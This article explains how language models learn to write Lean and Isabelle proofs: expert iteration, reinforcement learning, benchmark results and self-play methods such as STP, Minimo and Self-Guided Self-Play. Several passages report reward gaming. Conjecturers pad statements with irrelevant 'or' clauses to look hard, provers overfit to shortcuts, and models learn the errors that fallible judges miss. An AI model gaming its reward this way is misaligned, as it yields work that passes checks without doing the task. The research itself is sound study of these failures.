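# Self-play theorem proving, proof structure and checkable reasoning in language models

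## Proof assistants and how language models learn to use them

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language that a computer program can check step by step. Such a program is called a *proof assistant*; Lean and Isabelle are two widely used ones. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to confirm famous results, including the Four Colour Theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, though this took a great deal of expert labour, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field. Since about 2020 researchers have also trained large language models to write formal proofs. In one kind of training, self-play, the model also generates the theorems it trains on, so the training data can grow without human authors.

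Ordinary mathematical writing cannot be checked this way. A language model that answers a mathematical question usually produces *informal reasoning*, an argument in everyday language and notation that can be fluent but wrong. Comparing the final answer with a known solution catches some mistakes, but many problems require a proof and have no final answer. Even when there is one, a solution with a logical gap can reach the right answer, as *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) points out.

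One remedy is to have a second model check the proof. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdvancedMathBench* on 888 model-written proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, that experts had already marked as valid or invalid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but also about a fifth of the valid ones. These figures probably overstate the error rate on everyday material, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an automatic judge had given inconsistent verdicts. By contrast, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models judged correctness well but were too expensive for a large benchmark, while cheaper judges were inaccurate or favoured proofs by particular models. In both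 cases the judges are fallible, and a model trained to satisfy a fallible judge can learn to make the mistakes that judge misses.

### A short proof in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The following theorem states that x² + 2x + 2 is positive for every real number x.

```lean
theorem example_pos (x : ℝ) : 0 < x ^ 2 + 2 * x + 2 := by
  have h : x ^ 2 + 2 * x + 2 = (x + 1) ^ 2 + 1 := by ring
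  rw [h]
  positivity
```

The top line, the *formal statement*, names the theorem, introduces x as a real number, and states the claim after the colon. The words `:= by` open the proof. Lean then displays one *goal*, a claim that still needs a proof: `0 < x ^ 2 + 2 * x + 2`. Each command that follows is a *tactic*, which either turns the current goal into simpler goals or closes it.

The line that begins with `have` states an intermediate claim, or *subgoal*, that the expression equals (x + 1)² + 1, and labels it `h`. The tactic `ring`, which handles algebraic identities, proves it. Next, `rw [h]` uses the identity to rewrite the main goal as `0 < (x + 1) ^ 2 + 1`. Then `positivity` proves this last remaining goal, since a square is never negative and 1 is positive.

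The main idea in this proof is completing the square, which the author has to think of to write the `have` line. The remaining steps are routine, and tactics carry them out. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a collection of formal competition problems, includes a sample proof that also combines one idea with routine steps. The theorem says that every composite number ab equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the values x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and stock arithmetic tactics finished the proof.

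An author who cannot yet prove `h` may write `sorry` in place of `ring`. Lean then issues a warning, treats `h` as proved, and checks the remaining lines. This lets the author find out whether the theorem would follow from `h` before working on `h` itself. The proof is incomplete until every `sorry` has been replaced.

Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to decide whether a proof is correct. Each tactic builds part of a *proof term*, a complete low-level record of the derivation, and the *kernel*, a small component of Lean, checks that record against the rules of the logic. If the kernel accepts it, the result is a *checked proof*. If the author had mistakenly written (x + 1)² + 2 in the `have` line, `ring` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error there. A `sorry` enters the proof term as an extra axiom, so it needs a separate check. *SqueezeBench*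 (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026), a benchmark of mathematical bounds, rules it out by permitting only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs two independent kernels on every submission. Acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant.

Most recent language-model provers write Lean, and most Lean proofs build on existing libraries. The real numbers in the example, and the tactics `ring` and `positivity`, come from *Mathlib*, a large community library of definitions, theorems and tactics. Isabelle, an older proof assistant, has its own libraries and is usually based on higher-order logic, whereas Lean uses dependent type theory. Its Sledgehammer tool selects relevant facts, passes the goal to external automated provers and tries to rebuild any proof they find as an Isabelle proof.

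Most of the problems are written in ordinary language and have to be translated into a formal one. *Autoformalization* is the use of a model to do this. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, trained two translation models to vary the style of the output, and applied them to about 928,000 problems, mostly from competitions, school exams and web forums. They kept a translation only if it compiled in Lean with `sorry` in place of a proof and another language model judged it faithful to the original. Compilation is a mechanical test, but a translation can pass it and still state a different theorem. Checking for faithfulness, or *statement fidelity*, still depends on a model's judgment.

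### Learning from the checker

A proof assistant checks proofs but does not supply them, and human-written formal proofs are scarce because writing them takes specialist skill. *Expert iteration* is a way to generate more. The *prover*, the model that tries to prove formal statements, samples many candidate proofs. The proof assistant rejects those that fail, the prover trains on the rest, and the cycle repeats with a somewhat better prover.

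In 2022 OpenAI applied this idea to school competition problems in Lean and called it *statement curriculum learning*. Its researchers gave two reasons why self-play, which had mastered board games such as Go, would probably fail in mathematics. One was that a tactic can take any mathematical expression as its argument, so there are infinitely many possible moves, whereas a Go player picks from a finite set of points on the board. For example, one proof required an integer whose square equals ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n!, and the model proposed n + 1. OpenAI dealt with this by sampling tactics from a language model, which can write new expressions.

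The other reason was the lack of an opponent. A program that plays Go against itself always faces a player of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as the program improves. A prover is given a fixed list of statements, and when one is too hard, there are no easier versions to practise on. In place of an opponent, OpenAI used a hand-collected set of statements, without proofs, that ranged from easy ones to problems about as hard as the target benchmark. At first the prover could prove only a few. Each round of search produced new proofs, and training on them let the prover solve harder statements. After eight rounds it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad problems, compared with 29.3% for the best earlier system.

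OpenAI's prover used *step-by-step search*: the model proposed tactics for the current goal, Lean ran them, and the search continued from the resulting goals. In *whole-proof generation*, the model instead writes the complete proof from the statement alone, and Lean checks it at the end. Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover this way. In each round, their current model wrote 16 proofs for every statement in a set that grew to 1.78 million. Lean checked them all, and the researchers kept one correct proof per solved statement and retrained the original base model on all the proofs collected so far. They too ran eight rounds. Checking proofs by machine takes less effort than having a mathematician do it, but it still requires a lot of computation. On the full set, writing the proofs took six hours on 64 H100 processors, and checking them took ten hours on 8,000 ordinary processors.

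Generating a whole proof at once avoids the computation a search requires, but one faulty line ruins the attempt. In a step-by-step search, Lean rejects a faulty tactic immediately, and the prover can try another from the same goal. The stepwise approach remains attractive where computing power is limited. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes such a prover, built from scratch, that solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with roughly a ninetieth of the computing power used for a comparable earlier system. Many of the strongest recent systems combine the two methods by writing a proof and then revising it using Lean's error messages.

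The usual measure of a prover is *pass@k*, the share of statements for which at least one of k sampled proofs is correct. Goedel-Prover reached 57.6% on miniF2F at pass@32, which means that 32 attempts yielded a correct proof for 57.6% of the problems. The *pass rate*, by contrast, belongs to a single statement and is the share of attempts at it that succeed. If a prover's pass rate on some statement is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in k attempts is

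$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

The measure suits systems that write a fixed number of complete proofs, but it works poorly once a model can run Lean as a tool, read the error and try again within a single attempt, as Xue and Zhu (2026) discussed on the Lean community's forum. Scores for such systems mean little unless they are reported with the budget in tokens or dollars.

Expert iteration trains on successful proofs and discards failed ones, whereas reinforcement learning uses the proof checker's results to make the choices in rewarded attempts more probable and those in unrewarded attempts less probable. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result: 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 if it does not, even if the proof was nearly correct. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), a prover with openly available weights, was trained this way. The model received a statement to prove or disprove, submitted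 a proof, received the compiler's output and tried again. It succeeded only if a submission compiled before the budget ran out. When Lin and colleagues added reinforcement learning to Goedel-Prover, its miniF2F score rose above 60% at pass@32, but the resulting models tended to overfit to shortcuts and gained less from additional attempts.

### Why the training signal runs short

Both methods need the prover to succeed occasionally. If its pass rate on a statement is 1 in 10,000, the formula above gives sixteen attempts a probability of about 0.16% of producing a correct proof, so expert iteration would learn from that statement in only about one round in 600. Common versions of reinforcement learning compare each attempt's reward with the average over all attempts at the same statement, so they learn nothing from a statement when all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed. A prover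 can learn most from the statements it proves some of the time, and this set of statements changes as it improves.

Goedel-Prover's results illustrate how little training signal hard problems provided. Lean Workbook is a collection of about 140,000 formal statements, translated mainly from an online problem-solving forum. Earlier provers had proved 15,700 of them, and Goedel-Prover brought the total to 29,700, roughly a fifth. Some of the rest are presumably false or badly translated, and more practice won't prove those. On PutnamBench, the same model solved 7 of 644 problems with 512 attempts at each, about 330,000 attempts in total. Raising the number of attempts per miniF2F problem from 32 to 25,600 improved the score only from 57.6% to 64.7%.

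New statements could fill the gap if there were enough of the right difficulty. Mathlib contains many theorems, but Lin and colleagues found that they differ markedly from the problems on the usual benchmarks. Autoformalization adds more statements, but it only translates problems that people have already posed, and it can't tailor them to the level at which a given prover is stuck. A model that writes its own statements could in principle create new problems and match them to the prover's level, so researchers reconsidered self-play, which OpenAI had set aside in 2022.

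### The benchmarks and their current scores

This research often uses three collections of problems besides Lean Workbook, which serves mainly as training material. miniF2F has 488 problems, ranging from school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad, half for validation and half for testing. ProofNet has 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology. PutnamBench draws on the Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates in which the median score is typically zero. It now has 672 problems in Lean, with versions of most of them in Isabelle and in Coq, a third proof assistant.

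miniF2F no longer separates the best systems. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues the record goes from 29.2% in September 2021 to 99.6% in July 2025, when the system Seed-Prover solved all but one of the 244 test problems. Mistral AI reported 100% for Leanstral 1.5 in July 2026.

PutnamBench took longer to solve, but scores then rose quickly. At its release, Tsoukalas (2024) told the Lean forum that the methods his group had tried had together solved one Lean problem. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence claimed on its *Aleph prover* page to have solved all 672, with a budget that it raised in stages for the problems still unsolved. EasyProver, which Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, came within three problems of that total without any added training. It wraps Anthropic's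 general-purpose model Fable 5 in software that lets the model test tactics in parallel and delegate lemmas to copies of itself, more than 300 of them on the hardest proofs.

| Date | Prover | Lean problems solved | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods tried at release | 1 of 640 | Several existing provers and models | Tsoukalas |
| Early 2025 | Goedel-Prover | 7 of 644 | 512 whole proofs per problem | Lin and colleagues |
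| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | 8 attempts of up to 4 million tokens; about $4 per problem | Mistral AI |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | About $74 per problem on average, $1,469 at most | Logical Intelligence |
| October 2026 | EasyProver | 669 of 672 | General-purpose model, no added training | Ganguly and colleagues |

Three of these results come from companies describing their own systems. That matters less than for most benchmarks, because anyone who has the proofs can recheck them in Lean, and because Manrique and colleagues, who make no prover, count four systems that have reported a complete score. Comparisons between rows are less reliable. Leanstral 1.5 solved only 44 problems when Mistral AI capped each attempt at 50,000 tokens, so much of the difference between provers may come from how much computation each one used. Some systems also receive a proof in ordinary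 language as guidance. The problems have changed too, because Aleph flagged 28 formal statements during its run that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of the corrections.

Formal proving remains unsolved, despite full marks on competition problems. Leanstral 1.5 scored 34% on FATE-X, a set of doctoral-level problems in abstract algebra. Ganguly and colleagues built a new test from translated computer programs. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements from it, within half an hour each.

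EasyProver's score weakens one argument for self-play. If a general-purpose model like Fable 5 can prove nearly all of PutnamBench, a specialised prover has little room to do better on that benchmark. The result does not show that formal training is unnecessary, because Anthropic may well have trained Fable 5 on Lean code. The case for self-play now depends on three other claims, each of which needs separate evidence. The first is that self-play produces many verified proofs of theorems worth learning from. The second is that dividing a proof into lemmas and steps allows people as well as programs to examine a model's output. The third is that skill gained on formal proofs improves a model's informal reasoning, where there is no kernel to catch its mistakes.

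## How a model generates its own theorems and proofs

In self-play, a *conjecturer* writes new formal statements and a prover tries to prove them. A single model usually plays both roles. The proof assistant checks every attempted proof, and the results become training data for both roles. The conjecturer trains on statements that the prover proved only with difficulty. As the prover improves, only harder statements meet this criterion, so the conjecturer can stand in for the evenly matched opponent that OpenAI thought mathematics lacked. Unlike an opponent in Go, the conjecturer must not be rewarded when the other side fails, because it could then win every time by writing false statements.

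### Starting from axioms alone

OpenAI's other worry was that a prover has infinitely many possible moves. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* by working in a very simple formal system. Their agent, Minimo, starts with no mathematics except a list of axioms. They trained it separately on propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, and group theory. The arithmetic axioms cover zero, the successor function, addition, multiplication and induction. A small language model of about 8.5 million parameters both proposes theorems and searches for their proofs. Its initial weights are random, so at first it cannot write even a grammatical statement.

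*Constrained decoding* makes up for this. As the model writes a conjecture, a separate program works out which next symbols could still lead to a valid proposition, and the model must choose from those. Where the grammar requires a number, for example, the program rules out logical connectives. Every finished statement is therefore well formed, although it may be false. Fewer than a tenth of the samples fail, all because they reach the 150-token limit before the statement is complete.

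Minimo proves its conjectures in Peano, a minimal proof environment that offers a finite list of legal steps at each point. The model only has to rate these steps, and a tree search like those in Go programs explores the promising ones. When the search finds a proof, Minimo measures the conjecture's difficulty by how improbable the proof was under the current model. It labels a conjecture hard if its proof is among the least probable tenth, trivial if it is among the most probable half, and easy otherwise. The model trains on conjectures with these labels so that Poesia and colleagues can request hard ones in the next round.

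At first the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures, which leaves little to learn from. Minimo also learns from failed searches through *hindsight relabeling*. Suppose the model conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. No proof exists, but in applying the axioms the search may establish that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo treats this result as the original goal, removes the irrelevant steps, and uses it to train both roles. One search can yield hundreds of new true statements this way. When Poesia and colleagues turned relabeling off, the provable conjectures became easy in all three domains. In arithmetic, many of them added unnecessary assumptions to the conclusion 0 = 0.

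Each training run consisted of five rounds of 200 conjectures. Poesia and colleagues then tested the agents on human-written theorems from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and from ten levels of the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial. Success rates rose steadily over the rounds, although the agents had trained only on their own conjectures. Only the final arithmetic agent proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m. Its proof took 12 steps for the inductive case, compared with 7 in a human-written proof.

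The conjectures became harder, mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, an early conjecture was e = e, where e is the identity element. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof took nine steps, even though multiplying by e changes nothing. Poesia and colleagues blame this on the fact that Minimo can't store theorems and use them as lemmas. Every proof has to start from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. With a larger library, however, listing all the legal steps could become prohibitively slow.

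### How the Self-play Theorem Prover works

Dong and Ma (2025) applied self-play to Lean and Isabelle, where the number of possible steps is unlimited. Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) starts from a pretrained language model that can already write plausible formal mathematics, so it needs no list of legal moves and no constraint on what the conjecturer writes.

Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on human-written libraries such as Mathlib. Each example for the prover is a statement and its proof. For the conjecturer, Dong and Ma searched the library files for a lemma followed by two theorems, X and Y, whose proofs both use that lemma. The model receives the lemma, theorem X and the proof of X, and learns to write the statement of Y, which trains it to move from a known theorem to a related one.

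The self-play rounds draw on Lean Workbook, which Dong and Ma reduced to 89,221 statements by keeping one formal version of each problem. In the Lean run, they added the validation problems from miniF2F and ProofNet. The input to the conjecturer is a *seed theorem* from this collection that the model has already proved, together with the proof and a lemma used in it. In one example, the lemma is that a square is never negative, and the seed theorem is that a² + b² + c² ≤ 1/4 + a³ + b³ + c³ for non-negative numbers a, b and c whose sum is 1. The conjecturer produced a new inequality for positive numbers with the same sum:

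$$\frac{a^3}{ab}+\frac{b^3}{bc}+\frac{c^3}{ca}\ \ge\ 1-a^2-b^2-c^2.$$

Some lemmas, including the one about squares, appear in many proofs, so Dong and Ma limit each lemma to a tenth of the inputs. They also include inputs with a trivial lemma, which lets the conjecturer vary the seed theorem in any direction.

The prover then samples K = 32 proofs for each new conjecture and for each statement in the collection that it has not yet proved. Dong and Ma limit the number of conjectures to the number of unproved statements, which splits the attempts about equally between the two groups. The proof assistant checks every attempt and reports which lemmas the successful proofs used.

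### Choosing the training data

Dong and Ma estimate each conjecture's pass rate from 32 attempts to prove it. The conjecturer trains on a conjecture only if this rate is above 0 and at most 1/4, and a correct proof uses the lemma from the input. Without the lemma condition, the conjecturer could write hard statements unrelated to the seed theorem.

A low pass rate can also come from needless complication. To discourage this, Dong and Ma use what they call an elegance filter. They divide the length of the shortest correct proof by the length of the statement, and drop the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios. A long statement with a very short proof probably contains a lot of material that doesn't affect the difficulty. But the filter measures only length, so a contrived statement with a long proof can still pass.

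The remaining conjectures may still cover too few topics. In early experiments most of them were about algebraic manipulation, even when the seed theorems came from number theory. Dong and Ma therefore give the conjectures different weights in training, so that their mix of topics resembles that of the statements still unproved. They convert each statement into a vector using the current model, and count two statements as close if their vectors point in similar directions. The *Wasserstein distance* between two weighted collections is the lowest total cost of moving weight from one to match the other, where moving it between dissimilar statements costs more. The best weights have a simple form. If m statements remain unproved, each passes a weight of 1/m to its nearest conjecture, so that

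$$P(x)=\frac{\text{number of unproved statements whose nearest conjecture is } x}{m}.$$

A conjecture that resembles many unproved problems gets a large weight, and one that isn't the closest match to any of them gets no weight. Dong and Ma cap the weights at roughly three times the average because very large weights could make training unstable.

The prover has a looser rule and trains on correct proofs of any statement, generated or original, whose pass rate is below 1/2. Dong and Ma treat easier statements as trivial. The following table shows how the rules apply to four conjectures, each attempted 32 times.

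| Correct proofs | Pass rate | Does the conjecturer learn from it? | Does the prover learn from it? | Can it enter the final retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No | No | No |
| 3 | 9.4% | Yes, if it meets the lemma condition and passes the length filter | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 37.5% | No | Yes | No |
| 20 | 62.5% | No | No | No |

A conjecture with no correct proofs could be false, or true but too hard for the current prover. STP does not try to determine which. The pass-rate estimates are also noisy. If the prover's true pass rate on a conjecture is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%, so most conjectures at that level go unused even though they are provable.

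When training the prover, Dong and Ma weight each proof in inverse proportion to the number of correct proofs of the same statement. Otherwise, a conjecture with 12 proofs would count four times as much as one with three. They also give extra weight to shorter proofs and, in the Lean run, to proofs that Lean can check quickly. They added the preference for speed because Lean had been taking twice as long to check the proofs as the model took to write them.

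The prover trains on proofs from the last three rounds, so it may forget skills it learned earlier. To counter this, Dong and Ma periodically retrain from the base model on the correct proofs collected so far. They do the same at the end, because the constantly changing data can make training unstable. The final retraining uses the original fine-tuning data and correct proofs from all rounds, limited to statements with a pass rate of at most 1/4 and to 16 proofs per statement.

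STP depends on human-written problems more than the term "self-play" suggests. A proved conjecture can train both the conjecturer and the prover, but seed theorems come only from the original collection. The weighting also shifts the conjectures towards the statements in that collection that remain unproved.

### What STP proved

The Lean run started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which had already been trained on proofs from expert iteration. Over 48 rounds, the model generated 3.6 million conjectures and about 241 million short proof attempts, at roughly 200 tokens each. By the end, STP had proved 28.5% of the reduced Lean Workbook, or about 25,400 statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system trained by expert iteration. Goedel-Prover, from about the same time, proved 29,700 of the full 140,000 statements, so its percentage is not comparable.

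The earlier system also differed from STP in its base model and its method of search, so the doubling from 13.2% to 28.5% does not isolate the effect of the conjectures. For a fairer comparison, Dong and Ma ran expert iteration on their own base model with the same number of attempts per round. Each unproved statement received 64 attempts, twice as many as under STP, because none went to conjectures. STP still proved more statements, even when they improved expert iteration by also retraining on new proofs of solved problems.

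The 28.5% figure also understates the share of provable statements that STP proved. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged 13 of them unprovable, often because the original problem had left out an assumption. From this sample, they estimated that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection is provable. On that estimate, STP had proved roughly two-fifths to three-quarters of the provable statements.

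Dong and Ma tested whether the advantage lasts in a longer run in Isabelle. They used a language model to translate Lean Workbook into Isabelle and started from Llemma-7b, a general mathematical model not specially trained as a prover. To save computation, they disabled Isabelle's most powerful automated tactics, which lowered the scores. The run lasted 58 rounds and produced about 300 million attempts. At several points, they copied the partly trained model and continued training the copy with expert iteration or used it for plain repeated sampling. STP improved faster than both methods from each of these starting points.

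The Isabelle run also gives the clearest evidence of why the conjectures help. Dong and Ma counted the successes in a single round when the model had proved 11.4% of the collection. About 79,000 statements remained unproved, and of 2.5 million attempts at them, 131 were correct. Even if each correct proof was for a different statement, the model proved fewer than 0.2% of the remaining statements in that round. It proved at least 47% of the conjectures generated in STP training. That figure includes conjectures too easy for either role to learn from, but the conjectures still provided far more training signal.

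Dong and Ma also tested whether the conjectures helped on benchmarks other than Lean Workbook. They ran the final retraining twice, once with the proofs of conjectures and once without. On miniF2F, with 128 attempts per problem, the model scored 61.2% with them and 58.3% without. On ProofNet, the scores were 19.5% and 17.4%. The base model had scored 50.4% on miniF2F, so most of the improvement remained without the proofs of conjectures. The conjectures still contributed to that improvement, because training on them had helped the prover find the other proofs.

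With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP reached 65.0% on miniF2F and solved 8 of the 644 problems on PutnamBench, scores that later provers have far surpassed. Part of the miniF2F result may come from steering the conjectures towards the style of the benchmarks. In the second half of the Lean run, Dong and Ma weighted each validation problem from miniF2F and ProofNet 128 times as heavily as a Lean Workbook statement. A model trained for half as long on Lean Workbook alone scored 61.1% with the same number of attempts, still well above the base model's 53.3%.

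Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out conditions under which this kind of training could keep expanding what a prover can do. They describe all theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are neighbours only if every prover in a given class succeeds on them at nearly the same rate, and the conjecturer moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours. In the simplest version, the main condition is that no finite group of theorems is nearly cut off from the rest. For any finite set A of theorems, the number of links leaving A must satisfy

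$$|\partial A|\ \ge\ \frac{\deg(A)}{\kappa},$$

where deg(A) adds up the links at each theorem in A and κ is a fixed constant. If training also generalises reliably to theorems like those in the training data, the number of theorems that the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Whether real mathematics meets the condition is unknown. Chen and Li also note that the growing set could consist largely of related and unimportant results, such as ever more complex arithmetic problems. Their conjecturer can continue from the theorems it has generated, whereas STP always returns to its original collection, so the result does not apply directly to STP.

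### Using an untrained conjecturer

A strong general-purpose model can write conjectures without special training. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files from Mathlib and asked it for as many variations on their theorems as possible. The model wrote only the statements. An ordinary program added standard imports and copied the variable declarations from the original file, so o3 could not cite nonexistent libraries. Lean then checked that each statement compiled with `sorry` as its proof, that the `exact?` command failed to derive it from an existing theorem, and that the automated tactic `aesop` failed to prove it. Statements that passed the first two checks went back to o3 as material for the next round, for up to 15 rounds.

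Of 12,289 generated statements, 10,950 compiled, 4,130 of those were new, and `aesop` failed to prove 3,776 of the new ones. Onda and colleagues call these 3,776 statements non-trivial, but the tests show only that two automatic tools found no proof of them, so false statements can easily pass.

To test whether the conjectures were useful for training, Onda and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 192 of them, all about the interior and closure of sets in topology. The prover made 128 attempts at each conjecture before and after training. After ten passes through the data, its correct proofs rose from 2,285 to 3,657 out of 24,576 attempts. Another 24 passes, with 121 more conjectures added, raised the figure to 5,307. The number of conjectures with at least one proof barely changed, from 47 to 50. On 14 conjectures about a related concept that was absent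 from the training data, the prover solved nine both before and after training. Training mainly made the prover more reliable on theorems it could already prove. It never proved about three-quarters of the conjectures, and because the conjecturer was untrained, nothing in the process adjusted later conjectures to the prover's level.

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, in which the o3 model both writes conjectures and proves them, with no change to its weights. It tries up to 16 times to prove each conjecture, using Lean's error messages as feedback. Every proved theorem goes into a library, and o3 receives the whole library as part of its next prompt. Any improvement comes from these examples.

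Kasaura and colleagues compared this with a simpler loop in which o3 writes a statement and its proof together. Suppose the model proposes theorem T with probability s(T), and a single attempt to prove it succeeds with probability r(T). The simpler loop produces T in proportion to s(T)r(T), so easy theorems dominate. With up to N attempts at each statement, the proportion becomes

$$s(T)\left(1-(1-r(T))^N\right).$$

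If the model is equally likely to propose two theorems, one with a 90% success rate and the other with 5%, the simpler loop produces the easier one 18 times as often. Allowing 16 attempts per theorem reduces the ratio to about 1.8, but it produces fewer theorems in total because the prover spends more attempts on difficult statements.

Kasaura and colleagues gave o3 definitions of three little-known properties from topology under neutral names, so that it could not easily recall published results about them. One was *alpha-openness*, which a set has if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The target was Olav Njåstad's 1965 theorem that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. With equal token budgets, the Conjecturing-Proving Loop produced an average of 106 theorems per run and found the target in 5 of 20 runs, while the simpler loop averaged 328 theorems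 and never found it. Kasaura and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.024. The two-sided value is about 0.047, so the evidence that separating the two roles helps with this theorem is fairly weak. The Conjecturing-Proving Loop also generated longer proofs, which fits the prediction that it would find harder theorems.

The library seems to have helped the prover as well. When o3 tried again to prove the 2,123 theorems that the loop had generated, it proved 99% with the earlier library in the prompt and 91% with only the definitions. It proved the target theorem in 7 of 80 attempts with a library and in none of 80 without one. These comparisons somewhat favour the library, because they include only theorems that o3 had already proved once with that material available. The proof of the target theorem that Kasaura and colleagues print uses no library theorem as a lemma, so the library apparently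 helped by showing o3 how to approach the proof. When asked for a proof in English, with the definition but no library, o3 wrongly declared the target theorem false in all 16 attempts.

### What has been verified

Lean verifies only the formal proof of any theorem, including a generated one. A statement that a model invents in Lean cannot be a mistranslation, because it has no original in ordinary language. However, the seed theorems that STP takes from Lean Workbook can be mistranslated, and the conjectures generated from them may have the same oddities.

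The check does not measure whether a theorem is worth knowing. One sample output from STP's conjecturer concerns positive numbers a, b and c whose sum is 1, and part of its conclusion is

$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2}\ \ge\ \frac34.$$

Each denominator equals 1, so this reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4. The three conjectures that Dong and Ma chose to show STP's quality are better, but still close variations on their seeds. One replaces the constant √5/4 in a geometric series with a variable. Another weakens a fact about divisibility into an inequality that Dong and Ma describe as unusual and not tight.

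Lean also doesn't check the explanations that accompany a proof. Onda and colleagues print a verified theorem stating that if a set is alpha-open, so is the interior of its closure. The assumption is unnecessary, because every interior is open and every open set is alpha-open. An English comment in the proof claims that the closure of a set lies inside the closure of its interior. This is false for a single point on the real line, whose interior is empty. Lean accepted the proof because the tactics around the comment are valid. A prover trained on the full text of such proofs learns to write the false comment along with the correct tactics.

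## Why self-play stalls and how its problems are aimed at a target

Self-play can keep producing checked proofs after the prover has stopped improving on the problems its developers want solved. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) fixed a list of hard Lean statements, the *targets*, and counted how many the prover had solved as training continued. They argue that existing methods plateau because the conjecturer drifts towards complicated statements that don't help with the targets, and because the prover's attempts can become so alike that the conjecturer has nothing to learn from.

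### Conjecturer collapse

Most self-play methods reward the conjecturer based only on the prover's pass rate, and a cluttered statement can lower that rate just as a really difficult one can. For example, the conjecturer can use "or" to join a provable claim to several irrelevant ones. The whole statement is still provable, because it is true if any one of its claims is true, but the prover has to work out which claim to prove and will sometimes choose wrongly.

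When Bailey and colleagues trained a conjecturer on difficulty alone, the share of its statements with "or" in their conclusions rose above 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the target statements. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. After about 4 million sampled outputs, the conjecturer was producing many more statements that the prover could learn from, yet the prover did no better on the targets. Lean had verified every proof used in training, so a growing number of checked proofs is weak evidence that a prover is learning anything useful.

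This failure, called *conjecturer collapse*, may take many rounds to appear. The main experiment made more than 230 passes over its targets, whereas STP ran for 48 rounds in Lean. STP generated far more proofs in total, but spread them over many more problems.

### When the prover loses variety

The second problem is low *entropy* in the prover. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. A prover with high entropy might make eight different attempts at a conjecture and succeed in three. When entropy is very low, the eight attempts are nearly identical and tend to succeed or fail together. The pass rate is then usually 0 or 1, and the conjecturer earns no reward for either.

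Bailey and colleagues found that whether this happened depended on the reinforcement learning method. One method, CISPO, scores each attempt relative to the average for the same statement. Under CISPO, the prover's entropy fell rapidly, pass rates bunched at 0 and 1, and the conjecturer failed to learn. Adding self-play to CISPO left the estimated long-run solve rate essentially unchanged.

They had more success with a simpler rule, close to STP's, that trains the prover only on correct proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most 1/2. Under this rule, entropy still fell when the prover trained on the targets alone, though more slowly than with CISPO, but it remained stable with self-play. Bailey and colleagues suggest that new problems keep the prover's attempts varied, and that varied attempts give the conjecturer a range of pass rates to learn from.

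Even without a loss of variety, the conjecturer's task changes whenever the prover improves. *DARC* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which a prover of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi-\tau)}}.$$

A conjecturer that is rewarded most when the solver succeeds half the time should set the difficulty τ equal to the solver's ability φ, so the best difficulty rises as the solver improves. *DARC* argues that this makes joint training unstable and proposes training the two roles separately. But this model describes questions only by their difficulty, so it cannot represent a problem that is suitably hard but useless.

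### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues' method, *Self-Guided Self-Play* (SGS), is meant to prevent such problems. It begins each conjecture from an unsolved target, whereas STP begins from a theorem it has already proved. It also adds a third role, the *guide*, which rates how relevant and clear each conjecture is.

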